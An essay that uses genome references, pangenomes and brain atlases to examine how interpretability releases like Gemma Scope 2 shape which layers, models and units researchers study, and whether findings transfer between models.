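| Value of one project | Payoff each if unknown | Payoff each if known | Chance of finding a 10 if unknown | Chance if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
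| 0 | 7.31 | 7.75 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 | 8.62 | 8.00 | 34% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.76 | 20.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Average, weighted by probability | 8.35 | 9.05 | 41% | 31% |

Someone who maps one project at random and publishes the result would therefore raise the average payoff but make a breakthrough less likely. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a breakthrough would benefit people outside the group, whom the model leaves out.

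### The effect in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, mostly students, in December 2024. Groups of five looked for gems hidden behind five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. The gems were worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Some groups started with no information, and others saw what one mountain hid.

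Groups that saw a ruby earned about 5% less than groups that saw nothing. They did better in the first period and worse in the second, as the model predicts. They explored 45% of the hidden mountains, compared with 83% for groups without data. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups without data always found one, but groups that had seen a ruby found one only 46% of the time. The drop is 56 percentage points after adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

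In the model, groups that see a ruby never find a diamond, but real people explored more than the model predicts, especially those who were less averse to risk.

Competition weakened the effect. In one version of the game, only the first three people to choose a mountain in each period got paid. Seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, but it still reduced discoveries by about 24 percentage points, an estimate that is only marginally significant. When only the first person got paid, everyone had to spread out and the effect on discovery disappeared. Each version had 120 rounds, compared with 480 for the main experiment.

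### Early leads on disease genes

Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low HDL cholesterol, may be an example of a partial map misdirecting research. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link to the gene APOA1, which then received most of the attention. They didn't find the actual cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

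To see whether this is typical, Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They counted a score in the top 10% as a breakthrough, one in the next 30% as a medium lead, and anything lower as a weak lead. For each disease, they took the best lead scientists had found by 2000 and followed the research until 2019.

According to the abstract and introduction, which describe 3,864 diseases, a disease with a medium lead was 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than one with only weak leads, and breakthroughs came 2.8 years later on average. The main results table, which covers 5,519 diseases, shows smaller effects of 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The larger numbers match a robustness check limited to diseases with more than 25 publications, so the smaller ones are probably the better summary.

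Some diseases with a medium lead may have no important gene to find. Among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, the estimated delay is only 0.7 years and isn't statistically significant. Still, scientists studying diseases with a medium lead looked at fewer new genes per paper in the first few years after 2000.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also used an *instrument*, something that affects the early leads but shouldn't affect breakthroughs in any other way. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first. If a large share of a disease's genes with mouse counterparts are medium leads, scientists will probably find a medium lead early because those genes are convenient to study. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

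This method estimates that a medium lead makes a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delays it by 15.9 years. However, the comparison group here includes diseases that had already had their breakthrough by 2000, so much of the gap exists by definition. A disease with many medium leads among its mouse-compatible genes may also have fewer excellent leads, in which case the instrument would affect breakthroughs directly.

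The timing of the research is more convincing. After scientists found the first medium lead for a disease, the number of new genes they explored per paper immediately fell by about 24% of the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

The evidence on competition is weaker for diseases than for gems. For diseases with few research teams, a medium lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 16.5 percentage points. For those with many teams, the estimated reduction is 4.4 points, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large. The estimated delays are almost the same, at 2.5 years with few teams and 2.3 years with many.

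### Neglected genes on a complete map

Complete coverage doesn't guarantee even attention. Scientists have had a nearly complete list of human genes since 2003, but Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a calculation that 1% of genes still get 22% of all publications about genes. In 2018, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues attributed this concentration more to the history of the field than to what experiments can now do.

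Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, including Stoeger, later looked for the stage at which researchers drop the neglected genes (*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, 2023). Experiments might rarely detect these genes, experimenters might not report them prominently, or later researchers might not follow up. One of their datasets was 148 studies that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once. Together these studies detected significant changes in 18,295 genes, almost all of the genes that code for proteins. Their titles and abstracts named only 161 of these genes, which were much better studied than the rest. Later papers that cited the studies named 692 of the 18,295 genes, and these were similarly well studied.

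An abstract has room to name only a few genes, but that doesn't explain why it names the famous ones. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to happen between finishing the experiment and writing the paper. Studies that compare the whole genomes of people with and without a disease are a partial exception. They named 40% of the genes they detected, although those genes already tended to be well studied.

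Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to get more citations than papers on popular ones, so fear of being ignored is not a good reason to study popular genes. For large-scale experiments there was no significant relationship, so researchers running them have little to gain or lose in citations from either choice.

Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 proposed explanations and found that 33 were associated with which genes researchers highlighted. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA that saves laboratories work) for the gene. This suggests that tools attract research, but the whole analysis is correlational, and laboratories may also make plasmids for the genes they already study.

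Besides the streetlight effect, a map can misdirect research by containing errors. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) studied how drug companies react to genome-wide association studies, which scan the genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease. When one of these studies linked a gene to a disease, the average number of patent applications covering that gene and disease together more than doubled. But the average study reported 14 new links, of which 12 were false positives that larger studies later failed to confirm.

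Over a third of the patent applications pursued false positives, compared with about 86% if the choices had been random. Companies that had already published research on a gene were the most selective. Those without such knowledge reacted more strongly to the new data and were more likely to choose badly. If the same is true of interpretability, automatic labels for latents will be most misleading to newcomers, who also need them most.

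### Uneven detail in Gemma Scope 2

The four favoured layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each Gemma 3 model. In the 4B model, which has 34 layers, they are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. McDougall and colleagues list the following options for SAEs trained on the residual stream:

| | Every layer | Four favoured layers |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per dictionary | 16,000 or 256,000 | 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million |
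| Target number of active latents | 10 or 100 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Copies trained from different random starts | No | For one setting |
| Joint dictionaries for the four layers together | No | Yes |

Google's guidance increases the difference by directing most users to the favoured layers, which are 12% of the model's layers. In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the description that accompanies the files for the 4B chat model, Google recommends these layers to anyone who isn't doing a full circuit analysis. It also generally recommends medium sparsity, which is available only for those layers.

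Several published studies have followed these choices. The clearest case is *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas the 4B model can adopt. It noted that dictionaries with 65,000 latents and medium sparsity exist for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and used the first three to represent early, middle and late processing. It left out layer 29 because changing activations so late had little effect on the model's answers. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) analyzed exactly the four favoured layers in each of three Gemma 3 models, and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) did the same in two. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used two of the four in each of its models.

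Something similar happened with the first Gemma Scope. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a method for explaining latents on layers 10, 22 and 34 of Gemma 2 27B, again to represent early, intermediate and late depths. Lieberum and colleagues had released SAEs for only those three layers of the model.

Other researchers have not kept to the favoured layers. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) analyzed every layer of three Gemma 3 models with the smaller dictionaries, which are available for all layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used its own data to train transcoders for the 4B model.

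These are examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many studies follow the release in their choice of layers or tested whether the release caused that choice. Many would have sampled a few layers anyway. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* also covers four models outside the Gemma family and uses only three or four layers of each. Gemma Scope 2 may have influenced *which* layers researchers sampled without making them sample fewer. Researchers could check this by comparing studies of Gemma 3 with studies of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose public SAEs cover every layer. If researchers who study Qwen3 pick the same relative depths, the choice probably comes from habit.

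It's also unclear how much researchers miss by skipping layers. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a dictionary for layer 17 probably captures much of what is in layers 16 and 18. The same isn't true of computations, because each layer's MLP does something different. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders to trace how models handle stored information, and found that activity in the 4B model was concentrated in a hub at layer 31, which a study of only the four favoured layers would have missed.

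The hub didn't appear in the 1B model, where the activity was spread over layers 16 to 25. The released cross-layer transcoders cover only the two smallest models, so anyone who wants to use one to study this hub has to train their own. This is one way a release can encourage research on the smallest models.

Offering more dictionaries for some layers makes those layers easier to study but doesn't reveal how valuable the results will be, so it doesn't quite fit Hoelzemann and colleagues' model. Mouse counterparts of human genes are a closer parallel. Human genes that have one appear in the scientific literature about 2.6 years earlier than similar genes that don't.

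Labels and demonstrations are more like the known project with a payoff of 4. Someone who wants to detect deception can search Neuronpedia for a latent with that label, find one that works fairly well, and stop looking, even though an unlabelled latent or a simple classifier trained on the activations might have worked much better. Studies do rely on such material. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), for instance, used SAEs hosted on Neuronpedia and the public explanations of their latents. But no published study seems to have measured whether researchers favour latents that have a label or appear in a demonstration.

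### Possible remedies

Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights" that illuminate the entire search space, such as the Human Genome Project. For Gemma Scope 2, this could mean offering the recommended settings for every layer. This might not take many more resources. A dictionary with a million latents has about 16 times as many parameters as one with 65,000, so medium-sparsity dictionaries of the smaller size for the other 30 layers of the 4B model would have about as many parameters as two dictionaries with a million latents each. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tested how stable sets of latents are, notes that medium sparsity was available for only some layers, so at least some users would benefit from having it for every layer.

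The history of gene research suggests that equal coverage wouldn't be enough to spread research evenly. The Human Genome Project covered both famous and obscure genes, but researchers still concentrated on the famous ones, which had more background literature and better tools. Similarly, a laboratory that makes equally good dictionaries for every layer could still concentrate research on one layer by publishing tutorials about only that layer.

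Publishing failures looks safer. In the model, learning that a project yields 0 raises everyone's payoff and doesn't reduce the chance of a breakthrough, because people try the remaining projects. But this only applies if the project itself has no value. If an SAE finds nothing useful in a layer, the layer may be uninteresting or the SAE may be bad, and a report that confuses the two could discourage people from studying a layer that deserves attention.

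Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence of a high-value lead. This would be hard to apply to interpretability artifacts, because a laboratory usually can't tell which of a million latents will turn out to be important. The delay could also fail to keep intermediate results secret. If people know that a laboratory has studied something and that it publishes only its failures and its best results, they can infer from the lack of a release that the result was mediocre.

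Mapmakers can also mark the blank areas. Even a layer with a dictionary is only partly mapped. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* reports reconstruction errors of about 14% for its Gemma dictionaries and 34% for a Qwen one. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit-tracing graphs that trace a model's answer through a cross-layer transcoder include an *error node* for each token and layer, representing whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. In related work on circuits built from SAEs, removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the unexplained part mattered to the model's behavior. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, as an open problem.

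A browsing site could mark neglected areas too. Richardson and colleagues built a tool called FMUG that takes a list of genes from an experiment, shows how many articles exist about each, and lets scientists filter the list by what their lab can study. Using an early version, they found a little-studied gene called *Sfpq*, which led them to hypothesize that long genes become less active as animals age. Their own analysis of several species supported this, and two other groups soon published the same finding. The example is encouraging, but Richardson and colleagues chose it themselves, and nobody has tested whether the tool changes what scientists in general study.

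Such a test would be easier for language models. To measure directly how much influence a highlight has, Neuronpedia could feature randomly chosen latents on its front page and track whether they get more attention in later papers than similar latents it didn't feature. Richardson and colleagues propose a comparable trial for genetics, in which papers would name randomly chosen genes in their abstracts, but they note that abstracts have little spare room.

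## Representativeness: what one genome, brain or model can stand for

A complete map of one object can still mislead people about others of the same kind. The first gap-free human genome, completed in the early 2020s, is an extreme example. As Khamsi (2022) explains in *A more-inclusive genome project aims to capture all of human diversity*, its DNA came from a molar pregnancy, a growth that forms when a sperm fertilizes an egg with no nucleus. The cells had only one set of chromosomes, which made the sequence much easier to piece together, but no living person has a genome like that.

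A reference is representative to the extent that what is true of it is also true of the objects people compare with it. To achieve this, researchers can make the reference *typical*, by averaging many objects or choosing the most common form of each part, or *inclusive*, by storing enough different objects that most variations appear somewhere in the collection. Brain mappers have mostly tried to make typical references and geneticists are now trying to make inclusive ones, with quite different results.

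### How one man became most of the human reference

The leaders of the Human Genome Project planned to assemble the genome from the DNA of many anonymous donors. This would make each donor harder to identify and discourage anyone from claiming to own the sequence. They also wanted a genome that everyone could regard as theirs. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, an investigation that draws on more than 100 emails and other documents, describes how the plan failed.

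In the spring of 1997, ten men and ten women answered a newspaper advertisement and gave blood at a cancer institute in Buffalo, New York. According to their consent form, the researchers expected to take no more than 10% of the final sequence from any one donor. Pieter de Jong, who ran the work there, picked one man's sample and one woman's at random. His laboratory turned the man's DNA into a library of cloned fragments that other laboratories could sequence in parallel. Researchers call both the library and its donor RP11.

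Just over 74% of the draft that the project published in 2001 came from RP11. The paper listed seven other libraries, which contributed between 1.6% and 4.3% each. Four of those seven came from a single donor, de Jong himself.

The scientists involved disagree about why this happened. Francis Collins, who led the project, and his colleague Eric Green say the main reason was technical. People differ in large insertions and deletions, so joining fragments from ten people would have caused errors. They say RP11 was also the best library and the furthest along. Robert Waterston, who headed one of the largest sequencing centres, thinks these difficulties were minor because they affect only certain regions. He blames the race with Celera, though Collins denies that Celera was the driving factor. Waterston also says there was no second library to use, and de Jong's records show that his own laboratory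 hadn't finished its second one by September 1998.

Both explanations could be right, since blending libraries takes extra work and the race left less time for it. However, the project was partly responsible for the shortage of libraries. In October 1998 a group at Caltech had the material to start another library, but reported hearing that there was no longer much interest in new ones.

Collins had noticed the problem with the consent form in September. He wrote to colleagues that the word "expect" didn't technically forbid using more than 10%, "but how far can we push this?" Nobody had recorded which man was RP11, so getting his permission would have meant contacting all ten. The institute's ethics board voted unanimously against trying. It argued that an expectation is not a guarantee, that a search could threaten RP11's anonymity, and that delaying a medically useful genome would be unethical.

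Several ethicists who reviewed the decision for Undark were unconvinced. Hank Greely of Stanford pointed out that the 10% figure was a substantial part of the information about confidentiality in the donors' form. The direct harm to RP11 was probably small, because anyone with a matching DNA sample could identify him from 7% of his genome as easily as from 70%. But the project did not do what it had told donors it would, and it has never tried to inform them.

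The lottery prevented favouritism, but a sample of one person can't be representative, even if it is chosen at random. A 2010 study concluded that RP11 had a mixture of African and European ancestry. His DNA still makes up more than 70% of the most widely used versions of the reference, and Khamsi reports that 93% of the original draft came from 11 people.

Some DNA missing from the reference is common in other populations. About 80% of people in Papua New Guinea have a stretch of roughly 400,000 DNA letters that is almost absent from the rest of the world. In 2018, researchers who sequenced 910 people of African descent found a total of 300 million letters missing from the reference, about a tenth of its length. The reference also lacked a region involved in Baratela-Scott syndrome, which causes cognitive delays and skeletal malformations, so doctors had no quick way to check that region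 in their patients.

### How reference bias arises

Missing regions are the obvious problem. A subtler one occurs where the reference has the right region but a different version of it. Suppose that someone inherited the reference letter at some site from one parent and a variant from the other, and that a machine reads 100 fragments from each copy. The machine makes mistakes: out of each 100 fragments, 80 have no wrong letters, 15 have one, and 5 have two. The software discards any fragment that differs from the reference in more than one place. (Real software uses a graded score, but the effect is similar.)

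1. Fragments with the reference letter differ from the reference only through machine errors. The software keeps the 80 with no errors and the 15 with one, for a total of 95.
2. Fragments with the variant already differ in one place, so the software keeps only the 80 without errors.
3. The final count is 95 to 80, although the true ratio is one to one.

A common way to measure the bias, which *Tackling reference bias in genotyping by using founder sequences with PanVC 3* uses, is the share of fragments that support the reference version:

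$$\frac{R}{R + A} = \frac{95}{95 + 80} \approx 0.54,$$

where $R$ and $A$ are the numbers of fragments with the reference version and the alternative. Without bias it would be 0.5.

If the person has a second variant a few letters away on the same copy, the software discards every fragment that spans both variants, because each differs from the reference in at least two places. The person then appears to have two copies of the reference version. The bias is therefore worst where someone's DNA differs most from the reference. If the reference also stored the variant version, the software would keep 95 fragments from each copy.

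*Reference flow* (Chen, Solomon and colleagues, 2021) measured the bias with several references, using real data from one much-studied person at about 2 million sites where the two copies of the genome differ. A site counted as strongly biased if at least 80% of its fragments supported the same version.

| Reference | Excess of reference over variant fragments | Strongly biased sites |
|---|---|---|
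| Standard reference (GRCh38) | 7.2% | 44,810 |
| Standard reference with the most common version at each site | 4.0% | 46,416 |
| Graph containing known variants | 1.2% | 31,784 |
| 27 references used together | 0.8% | 30,317 |
| The person's own genome | −0.2% | 23,290 |

The bias is fairly small on average but concentrated in regions that are hard to read, where the standard reference produced an excess of 24%. The reference causes only some of the bias. Over half of the strongly biased sites remained even when the software used the person's own genome (last row), partly because the list of that person's variants was incomplete. Of the roughly 21,500 sites that a perfect reference could have fixed, the graph fixed about 60%.

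The typical reference in the second row, which uses the most common version everywhere, reduced the average bias but slightly *increased* the number of strongly biased sites. In simulations, using a separate reference of this kind for each of five broad populations, matched to the person's ancestry, barely helped. This makes sense because most human genetic variation is between individuals within a population.

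Using all five together worked better, but these typical genomes were too similar to one another to make an inclusive collection. On chromosome 21 they differed by about 15,000 letters on average, compared with 48,000 for real people from different populations. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with five more varied references, the new set closed 71% of the gap between the standard reference and a personal one, up from 51%.

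The size of the bias also depends on the kind of variant. In pigs, *Impact of index hopping and bias towards the reference allele* found that only about 1.3% of fragments failed to align because the reference had the other version of a site. In a cow, *Bovine breed-specific augmented reference graphs facilitate accurate sequence read mapping* found almost no bias for single-letter variants. But for insertions longer than 30 letters, only 26% of fragments supported the insertion, instead of the expected half or so. A small average bias can therefore hide a serious one for researchers who study large variants. *Measuring, visualizing, and diagnosing reference bias with biastools* (Lin, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) lists other subjects vulnerable to reference bias, including ancient DNA and highly variable regions.

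### What the pangenome changed

The human pangenome addresses this bias with a reference that branches wherever people's genomes differ. Its first draft, from 47 people, dates to May 2023 (Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, *Release Timeline*). *HPRC Data Release 2* (Human Pangenome Reference Consortium, 2025) announced data from more than 200 people. *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting reference, which contains 460 haplotypes, or single sets of chromosomes, two from each of 230 people.

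The consortium chose most of the new people with an algorithm that repeatedly adds whoever has the largest number of common variants still missing from the collection. If the collection already contains variants A, B and C, a candidate with D and E beats one with A, B, C and D, because the first adds two variants and the second adds only one. The algorithm thus selects for inclusiveness, regardless of how typical each person's genome is. It also uses the variants directly, so it doesn't need racial or national categories as a proxy.

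Lucas and colleagues tested the result against data from All of Us, a US research programme with sequences from about 440,000 people. They checked how many of the small variants found in those sequences appear in at least one of the genomes.

| Variants | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of at least 1% | 91.9% | 99.4% |
| Frequency of at least 0.1% | 62% | 83% |

Including 99.9% of the common variants would take a projected 932 haplotypes, about twice the current number. For the larger set, even 99% would take well over a thousand. These figures cover only changes shorter than 50 letters and describe participants in an American programme. They also measure whether the reference contains a variant, not how much more accurate a patient's results become. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* offers some evidence on accuracy, reporting that the first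 draft improved the detection of both small and large variants compared with the standard reference.

Whether a collection is inclusive depends on what people use it for. *Gastric cancer genomics study using reference human pangenomes* compared the consortium's first draft with a pangenome built from stomach tumours. Across 185 samples, the general pangenome detected 11,326 to 23,701 large variants per sample and the tumour one detected 10,696 to 16,923. Only 4,638 to 6,413 variants per sample were common to both. Differences in how the two were built may explain some of the mismatch, but a pangenome of healthy people would be expected to lack many variants that arise in tumours.

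More sampling also requires willing participants. Members of the Havasupai Tribe gave DNA for diabetes research and later discovered that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and migration. Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist and member of the Navajo Nation, told Khamsi that Indigenous groups might join large projects if they could do their own sequencing and control access to the data. Projects that aim for an inclusive reference therefore have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to keep their promises to donors.

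### One brain, 305 brains and six brains

Unlike DNA letters, brain images can be averaged, so brain mappers had an easier way to make a typical reference. The Talairach atlas shows why they wanted one, since it is based on a single brain that was smaller than most and treats the two hemispheres as mirror images, which real hemispheres are not.

The MNI template avoided relying on one person by averaging the brains of 305 volunteers, but they were not representative of the general population. Of the 305, 239 were men, and the average age was about 23. Averaging also blurs folds that vary from person to person, so the template has a smoother surface than any real brain.

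Researchers have since built templates for particular populations. In 2015, Peipeng Liang and colleagues made a set from scans of 2,020 Chinese adults. Compared with a later MNI template, theirs required less warping to fit Chinese brains and located the hippocampus more accurately. The two templates were also made with different scanners and methods, so ancestry may not explain the whole improvement. In a better-controlled 2020 study, Guoyuan Yang and colleagues built an American and a Chinese template from demographically matched groups and tested both on new scans from each country. Results were significantly less accurate for both groups when the template came from the other population.

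Matching the reference to the population thus seems to help more with brain templates than with single-sequence genomes. A likely reason is that fitting a scan to a template depends heavily on the brain's overall size and shape, so a modest difference between population averages affects every scan. Reading DNA depends instead on millions of separate sites, and an average can't capture an individual's combination of them.

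When tissue is scarce, neither averaging nor wide sampling is possible. Measuring gene activity at thousands of sites requires donated brains, and the Allen Human Brain Atlas has only six donors. Five were men, their ages ranged from 24 to 57, and only two brains were sampled in both hemispheres. Researchers nonetheless compare these maps with scans of hundreds of living people. Six donors are enough to check whether a pattern recurs, and in 2015 Michael Hawrylycz and colleagues ranked genes by how consistent their pattern of activity was across donors. A pattern found in all six brains is a much safer basis for claims about people in general than a pattern seen in one, though it could still be different in women, children or the elderly.

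### Which models researchers study

Interpretability researchers can run the same check by repeating an analysis on several models, but they have tended to choose the models easiest to work with. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model each paper studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns about 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much more capable open models were available.

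Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering was a large part of the reason. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so a researcher has to spread it over many devices before starting an experiment. This explanation is plausible, although they have an interest in it because their paper introduces a shared service that runs such experiments remotely.

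Nobody seems to have published a newer count. The 40% threshold would be less informative now, because even small models such as Qwen3-8B score far above it. Researchers still choose some models for convenience. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters because they made the experiments more manageable. It warns that much larger systems may behave differently.

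The sample is also narrow in language and architecture. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) found that the vast majority of work on describing a model's parts in words used English-language models and text. Barez and colleagues add that researchers developed most of the methods on standard transformers, while many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer of these models has from 8 to more than 256 small MLPs (the experts) and a router that picks a few for each token. If a researcher changes an activation, routers in later layers may pick different experts, which makes it hard to tell what the change itself did.

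### Do findings transfer between models?

Judging whether a finding transfers between two models requires deciding what counts as the same part in both. Attention heads can't be matched by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways in which parts could correspond: they could do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of neighbours, or occupy a similar region of the model's weight space. A finding may transfer in some of these ways and fail in others.

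Trott tested this on attention heads that look at the previous token. For each head $h$ and a passage of $n$ tokens, he calculated

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the one before. A head that only ever looked one token back would score 1. He used the Pythia models, a family made for research, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions that differ in their *random seed*, which sets the model's starting point.

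In all four model sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and the training step alone explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably more than their timing, especially between sizes. Someone who found such a head in one Pythia model could therefore predict when it would appear in another, but would have to search for where.

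Trott deliberately chose an easy test. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful for almost any language model, and the models tested shared a design and training data. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how attention heads handle ambiguous words, likewise repeated its experiments with other seeds and a larger Pythia model, and left other model families for future work.

Extending a study to another model family takes more effort. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) extended a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was public, but it was scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run.

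Barez and colleagues divide the wider evidence between two claims. *Weak universality* holds that models learn similar algorithms, even if they encode them differently. Attention patterns and circuits that recur across many models support this claim. *Strong universality* holds that models' internal representations converge. Its support comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak claim is true, researchers can use a catalogue of one model's latents to learn what to look for in another model, but not as a substitute for a catalogue of the second model.

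#### From small models to large ones

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped pieces of text by how a model's components respond to them. It first found clusters in the 14-million-parameter Pythia, then repeated the analysis on five more models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in the smallest one, which is encouraging. But the method also found fewer clusters in the larger models and worked less well on them. A method that becomes less sensitive as models grow will tend to find the simplest patterns again and miss new ones.

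*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) suggests that the design of a model's attention may matter more than its size to how its circuits are organized. It compared three types of circuit in six models that used one of two attention designs. In *multi-head attention*, each head has its own keys and values, the numbers used to determine where it attends and what it copies. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share them to save memory. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads and stayed the same across different inputs, while those in multi-head models of similar size were spread out and changed with the input.

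The comparison covers only six models, and grouped-query models tend to be newer and to have seen more training data, so the attention design may not explain the whole difference. GPT-2 and Pythia use multi-head attention, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention. If the result holds up, the early literature on GPT-2 and Pythia would describe messier circuits than those in the models people now study.

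Another approach is to build models that are easier to interpret, then extrapolate from small ones to larger ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained such models over a thousandfold range of compute and used the smaller ones to predict the properties of one with 8 billion parameters. The predicted loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, was within 0.11 nats of the true value. For interpretability, the paper reports only that the predictions stay within the metrics' natural ranges, which is a much weaker test.

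*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) proposes a series of interpretable models, up to the level of GPT-3, that researchers could study to learn which circuit patterns to look for in frontier models. It acknowledges that its method is too inefficient to produce an interpretable frontier model directly. The proposal depends on sparse and ordinary models sharing those patterns, which the paper calls plausible but does not establish.

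#### From base models to deployed ones

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot with further training, so a map of the base model may become outdated. Lieberum and colleagues, who built the first Gemma Scope, found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 also reconstructed the chat version's activations fairly well. The additional training evidently left most of the representation in place.

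The old dictionary could miss an important change even if its average reconstruction is good. If the later training adds a concept that the base model lacked, the dictionary has no latent for it, so the concept shows up as reconstruction error or as a mixture of latents that mean something else. This is probably the closest equivalent of reference bias in language models, because the dictionary is least accurate for what is new, which is often what a safety researcher wants to find.

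Outsiders can't check whether findings about open models transfer to closed ones. The review *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and design that each needs its own analysis. That may be too pessimistic given the evidence for weak universality. A company that owns a closed model could test this with little effort by taking a published finding about an open model, predicting what it implies for the company's own model, and reporting whether the prediction came true.

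Some findings may not generalise even within the model they came from. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with the type of evidence behind it. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A common problem was describing a result as general after testing a single set of inputs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the overstatement mostly to loose terminology and don't consider the findings unreliable. Still, if nobody knows how far a finding extends within the first model, its failure to transfer to a second is hard to interpret.

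### Does a reference have to be typical?

One could object that representativeness matters little, because a reference only has to be shared. The prime meridian works because people agree on where it is, even though Greenwich is not typical of the world. Geneticists in different countries can discuss the same site on chromosome 7 whether or not RP11 was genetically typical. Two laboratories studying layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B can compare their results directly, which they could not do if each chose its own, more typical model.

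This is right about naming positions, as long as the reference contains them. People have a great deal of DNA that no single reference contains. Lucas and colleagues found that an individual genome has more than 100,000 variants that existing single references can't describe succinctly. Sharing the reference doesn't help with these variants, so the consortium had to create new coordinates.

The objection fails for claims about a whole class. "Latent 500 in this dictionary responds to flattery" can be true however odd the model is, because it describes only that dictionary. But no number of careful experiments on Gemma 3 4B alone can establish that language models in general represent flattery in their middle layers. Agreement among researchers can't establish it either, since they may all be studying the same unusual model. A shared reference makes it easier to generalize from one model by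 mistake, because many papers that reach the same conclusion about it look like independent confirmation.

A laboratory that wants to support claims of the second kind has to choose which models to map. The pangenome is a better guide here than the average brain, because there is no average language model and no agreed population to sample at random. A laboratory could list the differences that seem to affect a model's internals, such as the type of attention, the use of mixture-of-experts layers, the main training language and the amount of later training. It could then map whichever model covers the most differences that existing releases lack. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of one model family, so it is well suited to finding out what changes with size. But a single dictionary for a model with a different design might reveal more about language models in general than one for a sixth size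 of Gemma.

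## Units: what an atlas divides its subject into

A unit of analysis is what researchers count, compare and make claims about. For geneticists it is usually the gene, for neuroscientists the brain region, and for interpretability researchers the neuron or the latent. People who use an atlas accept its units before they ask a question, because an atlas typically gives one label or one average for each unit and leaves out the differences within it.

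Suppose four neighbouring patches of cortex respond to a task with strengths of 0, 6, 6 and 0. An atlas that groups the first two patches together and the last two together gives averages of 3 and 3, which looks like a weak response everywhere. An atlas that puts the middle two in one region gives 0, 6 and 0. Both sets of averages are correct, but someone who has only the first set can't work out the second.

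A division is natural to the extent that independent methods produce it and it predicts differences that were not used to draw it. The islands of an archipelago are a natural division, since a mapmaker, a botanist and a linguist working separately would probably find many of the same boundaries. Counties are convenient for collecting taxes, but nobody studying the rocks or the plants would rediscover them. A convenient division can still be the better one for a particular job.

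### Maps of the cortex that disagree

The primary visual cortex is among the most natural brain regions. It contains a pale stripe that the anatomist Francesco Gennari saw with the naked eye in 1776. Brodmann later drew the border of his area 17 by looking at cells, and modern brain scans show that one map of the visual field ends and another begins in about the same place.

Most of the cortex has no such obvious borders. Brodmann's map of the human cortex has just over 40 areas. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas counted 107 in 1925. Cécile and Oskar Vogt, who looked at nerve fibres, counted about 200.

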